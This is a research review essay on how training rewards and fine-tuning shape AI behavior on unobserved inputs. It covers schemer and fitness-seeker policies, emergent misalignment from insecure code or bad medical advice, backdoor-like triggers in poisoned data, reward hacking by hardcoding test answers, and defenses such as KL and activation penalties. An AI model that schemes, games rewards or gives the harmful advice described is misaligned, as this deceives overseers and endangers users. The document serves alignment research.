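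Mallen says the model also leaves out some factors. The order of events can matter, because an AI that loses reward early for one way of cheating may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more. Developers also test AIs before deployment and retrain those that do badly, which could favor schemers if the tests can't detect them. Another commenter pointed out that the model omits reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and revises them. Mallen has since agreed that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives.

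### What reward changes in a mixture

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a special case that is simple enough to solve. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response y to each prompt x. Their toy model is a mixture of N policies,

π_w(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x),

where the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. (These are shares of the mixture, not weights of a network.) Each share comes from an adjustable number ηᵢ by the softmax formula, wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(ηⱼ) over all the policies. Training adjusts only the η's, and the policies themselves never change.

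Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts, and let R be the average reward of the whole mixture, which is the sum of all the wᵢrᵢ. Raising ηᵢ slightly increases wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and decreases every other wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Adding up the effects on R gives the gradient, so under gradient ascent

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

The only properties of policy i in this equation are its share and rᵢ. The equation has no term for what the policy would do on prompts outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses its whole share.

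They also prove something less obvious about ties. Let vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ). Then dvᵢ/dt = −(rᵢ − R)/Z, which is the same for any two policies with equal reward, so the difference between their v's never changes. If both have the highest reward, both v's shrink. The ratio of their shares is

wᵢ/wⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ = 1 + (vⱼ − vᵢ)/vᵢ,

and this keeps growing if policy i started with the larger share. Training thus widens a lead that reward did nothing to justify.

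The paper leaves open whether one of the tied policies takes over completely, but in this toy model the one with the largest initial share does. The rates wᵢ(rᵢ − R) add up to zero, so the sum of the η's is constant. The η's of the losing policies fall without limit, so the η of at least one winning policy must rise without limit, which sends its v to 0. Because the differences between the winners' v's are fixed and no v can be negative, only the smallest v can reach 0, and it belongs to the policy that started with the largest share. (Policies that started exactly equal stay equal.)

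Suppose the coding agent starts as a mixture of an honest policy with a 50% share, a fitness-seeker with 30% and a schemer with 20%. The honest policy gets a reward of 9, and the other two get 10. By the time the honest policy's share has fallen to 1%, the fitness-seeker has about 82% and the schemer about 17%. If the schemer had started with 30% and the fitness-seeker with 20%, the schemer would have about 82% instead.

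The update rule also affects the outcome. Natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the probabilities, keeps the ratio between tied policies fixed. With this rule, the same agent would end up as 60% fitness-seeker and 40% schemer. The reward, training prompts and starting point are identical in the two cases, so the training signal alone doesn't determine the unobserved behavior.

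### Language models built as mixtures

To see whether real training behaves like this, Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that resemble such mixtures. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, and multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark, each prefixed with "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then wrote answers for two invented characters, who both begin by giving their name. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the opposite. After they fine-tuned the model on 1,500 of these answers to 375 questions, it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

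They then applied reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with the A label. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Over five runs, average accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions, close to the original model's 65%, but fell from 40% to 0% on B questions. The underlying questions were the same, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. It had learned to answer as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses B questions. Training on B questions instead made the model answer as Bob, and its accuracy on A questions fell to 0%.

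This signal was purely behavioral and used no B questions, yet it completely changed the answers to B questions. This happened because the first stage of training had produced starting weights that tied correct answers on A to refusals on B. If Alice had answered both kinds of question correctly, the same reward would presumably have improved both.

The effect also appeared in three other models. The largest, with 27 billion weights, went from 46% to 92% on A questions and from 44% to 0% on B questions. The effect didn't require artificial labels. In one version, Alice answered ARC-Easy questions and refused questions from RACE-Middle, another benchmark, while Bob again did the opposite. Training on RACE-Middle raised accuracy there from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from 37% to 0%.

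In another version, neither policy had a name. One reasoned in English and answered A questions, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered B questions. The researchers rewarded correct final answers to B questions and never rewarded the language. The share of A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%, and its accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

With more policies, training can pick out the one that answers only the labels used in training. The experiment used six labels and twenty policies, each answering a different set of three labels and refusing the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model almost always followed the policy that answers exactly those three. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on them and fell to 0 on B, C and E. The experiment imitates the worrying possibility that training teaches a deceptive model to recognize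 which tasks belong to training, and so makes it more confident about misbehaving on the rest.

A final experiment tested a safeguard described by Vivek Hebbar, in which a model is repeatedly retrained on recent tasks. Questions were labeled by year, and three policies answered those up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the initial training data, respectively. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. The 2026 policy earns the same reward on these questions but started with a smaller share. The 2025 policy's lead over it grew from 15 to 5 in the data to at least 81 to 19, as the toy model predicts when two policies earn equal reward. Training on 2026 questions then raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions was 0 throughout.

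No policy in the mixture answered 2027 questions, which makes that zero less surprising. Reinforcement learning can also change policies, not just choose between them, so a longer or more varied run might have produced a policy that did answer. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as deliberately artificial proofs that such failures can happen and make no claim about how often ordinary training causes them.

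### Two buttons

In all these experiments, one question with the other label is enough to distinguish the policies. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example with two tic-tac-toe players. The first works out the best move from the rules, and the second looks up each position in a table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. Then the first player adapts, while the second keeps making the old moves.

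Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what remains unknown when no such test is left. They study how a machine could work out what people want by watching them. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the machine already knows what a person would do in every situation.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides the explanation of a person's behavior into two parts. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. The pair fits the person's behavior π if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem states that for any behavior and any reward function, some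 planner turns that reward function into that behavior. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π for every reward function.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and always presses the left one. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
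| Indifferent: presses left regardless | 0 | 0 | Left |

The agent may like the left button, dislike it or have no preference. The indifferent planner is also consistent with a reward of 1 for the right button, so the agent could prefer the button it never presses.

This matters to anyone who wants to press a button on the agent's behalf. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, pressing the wrong button can reduce the agent's reward by 2. Either button risks that full loss. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1 but can't guarantee anything better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

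One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Since applying p to R gives π, no pair can be much simpler than π itself. A program that already contains π needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. A sensible account of what someone wants is therefore about as simple as an account on which they want the exact opposite and always act against it. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.)

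They also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much participants would pay for goods. Most people would call that a bias, but you can't tell that from the behavior alone. This conjecture is the weaker part of the argument, since a complicated account could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behavior. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

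People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

Mallen's definition of a motive allows the same freedom. A footnote in *The behavioral selection model* points out that any AI can be described as seeking exactly the action it takes in each situation. This description is the rational pair in the table. Mallen considers the flexibility useful because a motive in the behavioral selection model is only a tool for predicting behavior.

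### Whether there is a goal to measure

If two motives always produce the same behavior, there may be no fact about which one an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, attempts to measure it show only how well some formal model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a definition by MacDermott and coauthors, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it optimizes for that goal. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering. Even if there is cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behavior in the maze would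 fit each description.

They don't expect that looking inside the system would reveal its goal, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse may reliably find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and gave the raw weights to another classifier that had to identify each network's task. That classifier did no better than chance.

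This experiment is weak evidence that the information is missing. A network's weights determine how well it classifies examples from each task, so anyone could run it on both and see which it classified well. The information was probably there, and the classifier failed to extract it. The paper acknowledges that the classifier's design may be partly to blame.

Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about internals. They describe a poker player with a strong hand who must call or fold against a confident opponent, and who calls. She may want money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The action is the same in both cases, but inspecting her algorithm could show whether she used the cards or his behavior. This would work only if the observer knew what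 the parts of the algorithm represented, since a variable named "card estimate" might represent something else.

Some evidence also suggests that goal-directedness is a stable trait. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well models do on a task with how well they would do if they fully used the abilities they show elsewhere. The models ranked roughly the same on all four combined tasks, which the paper describes as a sign of an intrinsic property. The ranking may well help predict how fully a model will use its abilities on a new task. But Rajcic and Søgaard could accept the ranking as one more observation of behavior, and we couldn't learn from it whether the agent with two buttons likes or dislikes left.

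### When somebody changes the agent

The best reason to care about the remaining difference is that people modify agents. Imagine two machines that always press left. One stores 1 for left and 0 for right, and a separate part picks the larger number. The other stores −1 for left and 0 for right, and its separate part picks the smaller number. An engineer then replaces that part in both machines with a new one that picks the larger number. The machine that stored 1 and 0 still presses left, but the one that stored −1 and 0 switches to right. No one could have predicted this from a record of their earlier behavior, however complete.

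Developers often modify AI systems through further training. In the network with a second path, the same further training changed one of two behaviorally identical models but not the other. In a more realistic example from Mallen, an AI loses reward because it refuses to hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might make it want to hardcode answers or make it believe that its developers want this. The AI behaves the same way in both cases until somebody convinces it that its developers don't want hardcoded answers.

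But these examples show only that the internal cause matters. To predict what the two machines will do with the new part, the engineer needs to know the stored numbers and which part is being replaced. Calling the −1 a "dislike" adds nothing, because the prediction would be the same if we said that the second machine likes the left button and stores its likes with a minus sign.

The choice of description matters when the aim is to serve the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that uses advertising, drugs or brain surgery to make a person pursue whatever the machine has chosen. On one account, the person is still rational and has a reward function that favors the old behavior before the manipulation and the new behavior after it. On another, the reward function favors the old behavior throughout, and the person now acts against it. Both accounts fit all of the person's behavior.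 The manipulation counts as a harm only on the second account, and choosing that account requires a normative assumption.

Developers who want to keep an AI under control have an easier problem, because they only need to predict what it will do, including after further training. A loss computed from the stored numbers can help with this, because its value can differ between the two button machines. But to penalize a dislike of the left button, whoever writes the loss must first decide whether a stored −1 is a dislike or a like written with a minus sign.

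## Bad medical advice learned narrowly and broadly

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately gave their models several policies before rewarding any of them, but training on one kind of question can change answers to other kinds even without such preparation. In 2025, Jan Betley and coauthors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset in which an assistant asked for help with Python wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

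Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on harmful answers in one domain makes a model misbehave in others. The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or which historical figures to invite to dinner. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

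The training signal is ordinary cross-entropy on written answers, so it is purely behavioral. Training changes the model's answers about whom it would invite to dinner, even though no training example mentions dinner guests.

### One hundred models with nearly the same score

In an earlier experiment, the same training produced very different behavior from run to run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the kind used in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

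The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set that exposes reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using it will wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with an average of 19%. The runs differed far less on passive sentences, where "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply that the student stopped the doctor. All the models scored between 0% and 4% on these, so they almost always agreed on the wrong answer.

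McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, and that the one a run reaches depends on chance. A 2022 finding by Juneja and coauthors about the same 100 models, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. The models that did well on the shortcut test and those that failed it lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

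Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a similar alternative in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size changed during training, to find a run that fit the advice at least as well as another but behaved better in general. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage was about 4 points out of 100. Lower training loss usually went with worse behavior elsewhere. The search covered one model and one dataset, and it varied only the step-size schedule, not the loss.

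### Making a model learn only the medical part

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, did change the loss. They first fine-tuned a chat model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They wanted a model that would learn to give bad medical advice without also giving misaligned answers to general questions.

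Mixing in good advice on other topics didn't work well. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment fell to 0% only with twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded with a KL penalty. For each medical question, GPT-4o wrote a parallel question in another domain, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The penalty compares the next-token probabilities of the model in training with those of the original chat model on these texts. If one model gives token t the probability p(t) and the other gives it q(t), the KL divergence is

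KL = the sum over all tokens t of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)).

This is 0 when the two models agree exactly. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one model and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other give about 0.37. The full loss is

cross-entropy on bad medical advice + β × average KL on the other domains,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
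|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| One bad medical example to twelve good ones on other topics | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other domains | Up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty is itself a loss on outputs, applied to more inputs. It uses no activations or probe, and its target is the original model's probabilities. Someone who thinks dispositional signals offer nothing beyond more graded examples can fairly cite this result, because graded examples were enough to separate two very different dispositions. But the penalty also affected behavior on inputs it was not applied to. It was applied to parallels to medical questions, while the general test includes questions about things like dinner parties.

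The failed mixtures show that two losses on outputs can have very different effects on similar topics. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of one token at each position, whereas the KL penalty depends on the whole distribution. The penalty could also be very strong (β was a million in one case) without reducing the number of medical examples. The comparison doesn't establish which difference mattered more.

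### Efficiency and stability

To find out why ordinary training produces the general solution rather than the narrow one, Soligo and colleagues compared pairs of narrow and general models. They froze the original weights and trained a small addition in the 24th of 48 layers. The addition was either a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the layer's activations, or a LoRA adapter, which is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. They used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, where a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

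They called a solution efficient if it reached low loss with a small norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. To measure this, they multiplied each solution's trained parameters by different factors and recorded the loss on the medical data each time. In most cases, the general solution reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one. The general solution also had the lower loss when each was scaled to its own best norm.

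The medical loss alone therefore favors the general solution over the narrow one, so no outside preference is needed to choose between them. The schemer and the fitness-seeker, by contrast, earned the same reward. The medical result is about small additions trained in the usual way. If all the weights could change, the measure D would still be large, as it is for nearly every signal in a large network.

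Stability means that small disturbances do little harm. If x is the trained vector or matrix, the researchers replaced it with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y has the same norm as x, so does x′, and only the direction changes. At every noise level, the medical loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

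The researchers also trained a narrow model, then removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical examples alone. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters returned to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. Apparently no barrier of high loss kept them at the narrow solution, whereas such barriers do separate the BERT models in different basins. Adding the penalty to an already broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. In these experiments, the loss used at the end of training affected the result more than the starting point did.

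A developer who relies on such a penalty would therefore have to keep it in place during later training on similar data. Efficiency and stability also don't explain why a language model can represent general misalignment so efficiently in the first place. Soligo and colleagues did find that the general solution affects the model's predictions on text like its original training data more than the narrow one does. Experts surveyed before the results were known had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

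### An imperfect "if medical" filter

The researchers suggested that the losses differ because a narrow model has to both identify medical questions and answer them badly. If it fails to identify one, it gives good advice where the training data contains bad advice, and cross-entropy penalizes such mistakes heavily. A model that always answers badly doesn't need to identify medical questions.

Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The narrow model gives it 0.95 when the filter works but only 0.01 when it fails, which happens on 2% of medical questions. Its average loss is

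0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 4.605 ≈ 0.142.

The narrow model gives the bad answer a higher average probability, 0.93 rather than 0.90, but still has the higher loss. With these invented numbers, the narrow model would have the lower loss only if the filter failed on fewer than about 1.2% of questions.

One reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that treating doubtful questions as medical would hardly explain why a model would invite Hitler to dinner. The reader suggested that training may favor a simple policy because it gets a simple policy working well sooner than a complicated one. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and thought that a general change of character might be easier to learn than a rule that depends on the topic.

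The filter hypothesis is most plausible for the steering vector. It adds the same numbers whatever the topic, so any filter must come from how the later layers respond to them. But the researchers presented the hypothesis as a possible explanation and had not yet measured whether a few badly missed examples account for the gap in loss.

### Hidden misalignment behind a rate of 0%

With a weaker KL penalty, some models also gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but they became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. These models had learned the general solution, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not become broadly misaligned under scaling, and the researchers used these as their narrow solutions.

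A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we multiply the change made by fine-tuning by α, so that α = 1 gives the trained model. Suppose also that the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −10 + 4α in one model and stay at −10 in the other. At α = 1, the first model gives a misaligned answer about once in 400 tries and the second about once in 22,000, so sampling a hundred answers from each would probably reveal no difference. At α = 3, the first model gives a misaligned answer 88% of the time, while the second model's rate is unchanged.

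The scaled model has different weights, so its answers are not strictly the trained model's behavior. Like replacing a part in the machines that always press left, the test can reveal a difference in internal causes that the usual questions don't reveal. Here it may also amplify a small difference in probabilities that was already present. Someone who looked only at the sampled answers could have mistaken the weakly penalized model for a narrow one.

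A rate of 0% can also be misleading if the test doesn't include the inputs that trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

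They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. Misaligned answers became more common when the prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples. With this instruction, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 benign conversations did not reliably remove the effect either.

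These experiments tested mixtures and later training on good data, not the KL penalty, so they don't show that the narrow medical models have a similar trigger. They do suggest that it would be useful to test those models on general questions with a medical flavor. Good examples on other topics had taught the recipe model where to behave well, but it could still misbehave on prompts similar to the bad examples.

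### Judges, questions and training data

Several papers in 2026 questioned how well researchers measure emergent misalignment. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd data, which led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time when the data expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% when it had scatological themes. A rate of a few percent may therefore reflect the judge or the strangeness of the data.

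The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions. Betley and coauthors picked the eight standard questions because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on those eight but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) found that the usual judge also marks answers as misaligned when they only carry over the training format, such as a database query in reply to a personal question. A commenter replied that one question clearly unrelated to the training data is enough to show the phenomenon exists, though not to measure how large it is.

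These problems make small rates and comparisons between papers unreliable, but they don't easily explain a difference between about 40% and 0% when two models are given the same questions. Larger tests have also reproduced broad misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts outside the training domain and found misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases for a model trained on medical advice, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

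How common the effect is depends heavily on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three did with just one. The BERT models varied in a similar way. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of performance on the coding task. Bad medical advice made all 12 models broadly misaligned, and stopping early never avoided this at that level of task performance. This may be partly because their test questions about harm and safety are closer to medical advice than to code.

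*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior outside each training domain. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible change), the average shift ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. The model with the largest shift also scored almost 7 percentage points lower on ordinary tasks, so some of its shift may be lost competence.

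In the same experiment, among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior, most often deception. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The disagreement may come from the choice of models. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code only above 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion. They also used only one seed per combination.

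### How general the general solution is

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but questioned how easily good data reverses it. In their first experiment, a few dozen examples of safe financial advice seemed to reverse a model's misalignment and protect it from later bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. They studied one base model and mainly financial advice, and did not repeat the tests of efficiency and stability.

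A stronger challenge concerns what fine-tuned models have in common. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in their activations. Researchers can strengthen or remove this direction to control the misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found the same agreement only among models trained on similarly formatted datasets. In one base model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while the similarity for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

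Li and colleagues also found that the effect weakens with distance from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil persona.

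That conclusion doesn't rule out a shared internal cause within one model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Such a cause could be necessary for the misbehavior and still be activated more strongly by prompts that resemble the training data. If so, "narrow" and "general" are the ends of a range, and even the general solution affects some unobserved inputs much more than others.

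## The same constraint placed on outputs and on activations

The KL penalty that kept a model's bad advice confined to medicine was a loss on outputs. If a training signal were dispositional because it was computed from activations, a loss on activations with the same aim should constrain unobserved behavior better than a loss on outputs. Several groups have tried both kinds of loss on the same models, some to prevent emergent misalignment and others to make models ignore hints and tricks in a prompt.

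### Defenses for a fine-tuning service

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defenses that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. Their criteria were that the model should stay aligned on general questions, still learn the narrow behavior in the customer's data even if that behavior is bad, learn harmless tasks well, and give coherent answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 5,400 bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, and tried several additions to this training.

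The KL penalty gives a loss of the same form as in the medical experiments:

cross-entropy + λ × KL.

Soligo and colleagues had applied their penalty to other domains, but this one applies to the same texts as the cross-entropy. The activation penalty, a method called LDIFS, has a similar form:

cross-entropy + λ‖x − x₀‖².

Here x is the list of activations of the model being trained, at every token in every fifth layer, x₀ is the same list for the original model, and ‖x − x₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences.

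Preventative steering adds no penalty. During training it adds a fixed vector e to the activations h of one layer,

h̃ = h + αe,

and the developers remove the vector afterwards. To get e, the researchers averaged the activations behind answers written under an "evil" instruction and subtracted the average for answers written under a helpful one.

Interleaving mixes ordinary questions and answers into the training data. The researchers picked these examples either at random or by the score

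s = (L_bad − L_good)/(L_good + ε),

where L_good is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, L_bad is the average for several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. The score is high for answers that the aligned model predicts much better than the misaligned ones do. (The paper calls this a perplexity gap, since perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.) The researchers also dropped refusals from the selected examples, because they had made the trained models less coherent.

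The table gives averages over the four datasets for the smaller model, in percent. Both versions of interleaving added 5% more data.

| Addition to training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the training domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty on outputs | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Squared distance between activations | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
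| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The output penalty appeared to work, but the activation penalty was probably too weak to hold the activations in place. It had no apparent effect, even on bad answers in the training domain, which also depart from the original model. Values of λ from 0.01 to 1 all gave nearly the same result. If the penalty was too weak, we can learn little from the experiment about one that holds the activations in place.

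The KL penalty did constrain the model, sometimes too much. In one harmless task, the model had to do arithmetic with the meanings of the operator symbols swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task, but accuracy stayed at 0% or 1% with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did not hurt performance.

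Kaczér and colleagues conclude that the selected examples did best overall, because they nearly eliminated general misalignment without interfering with learning. The larger model needed more of them. With 5% extra data, its misalignment rate still reached 8% on one dataset, and it took 50% extra data to bring the rate below 0.5% on all four. Each of these scores comes from a single run.

The defense that worked best is also the most behavioral, since it only adds more graded examples. But it may be less effective than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can produce a model that seems aligned until a prompt contains cues from the bad data, even when insecure code makes up only 5% of the mixture. The general test used the eight standard questions, which would probably miss misalignment triggered by legal or medical cues.

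### Penalizing twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, got much better results from an activation penalty by applying it to particular features. To find these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned through training on bad financial advice, and identified the features that had changed most. Then they tested whether pushing the original model along a feature caused misbehavior and whether pushing the misaligned copy the other way reduced it. They kept the twenty features with the most reliable effects.

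Let zₖ be the activity of feature k in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ its activity in the original model on the same text. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × the average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)².

For features that fall with misalignment, the difference is reversed. A feature can move in the safe direction at no cost.

The misalignment rate on general questions fell from 40% to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but 12% of the answers were incoherent at the higher value. Across six training domains, the penalty gave a better trade-off between general alignment and learning the narrow task than a KL penalty, preventative steering or inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts.

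Here an activation loss clearly beats an output loss, but the search for its features used a misaligned model and that model's behavior on 44 prompts outside finance, and the KL penalty used neither. Penalizing random features, or those that had changed most, had a partial effect or none. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which features to penalize. Kaczér and colleagues had also used misaligned models to select their examples, but neither paper compares those examples with the twenty features.

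An output loss can also target a single trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained models on number sequences written by a model with malicious instructions. The trained models picked up some of the malice, although the numbers had no visible connection to it. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues measured

drift = w·(ℓ − ℓ₀),

where ℓ lists the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to a fixed set of answers, ℓ₀ lists those of the original model, and w is a fixed list of weights that picks out the trait. The penalty is zero while the drift stays within a narrow band and grows with the square of the distance outside it. It reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% at little cost in accuracy on the number task. This loss depends only on output probabilities, yet it restricts movement toward one trait and leaves other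 changes free, much as the penalty on twenty features does.

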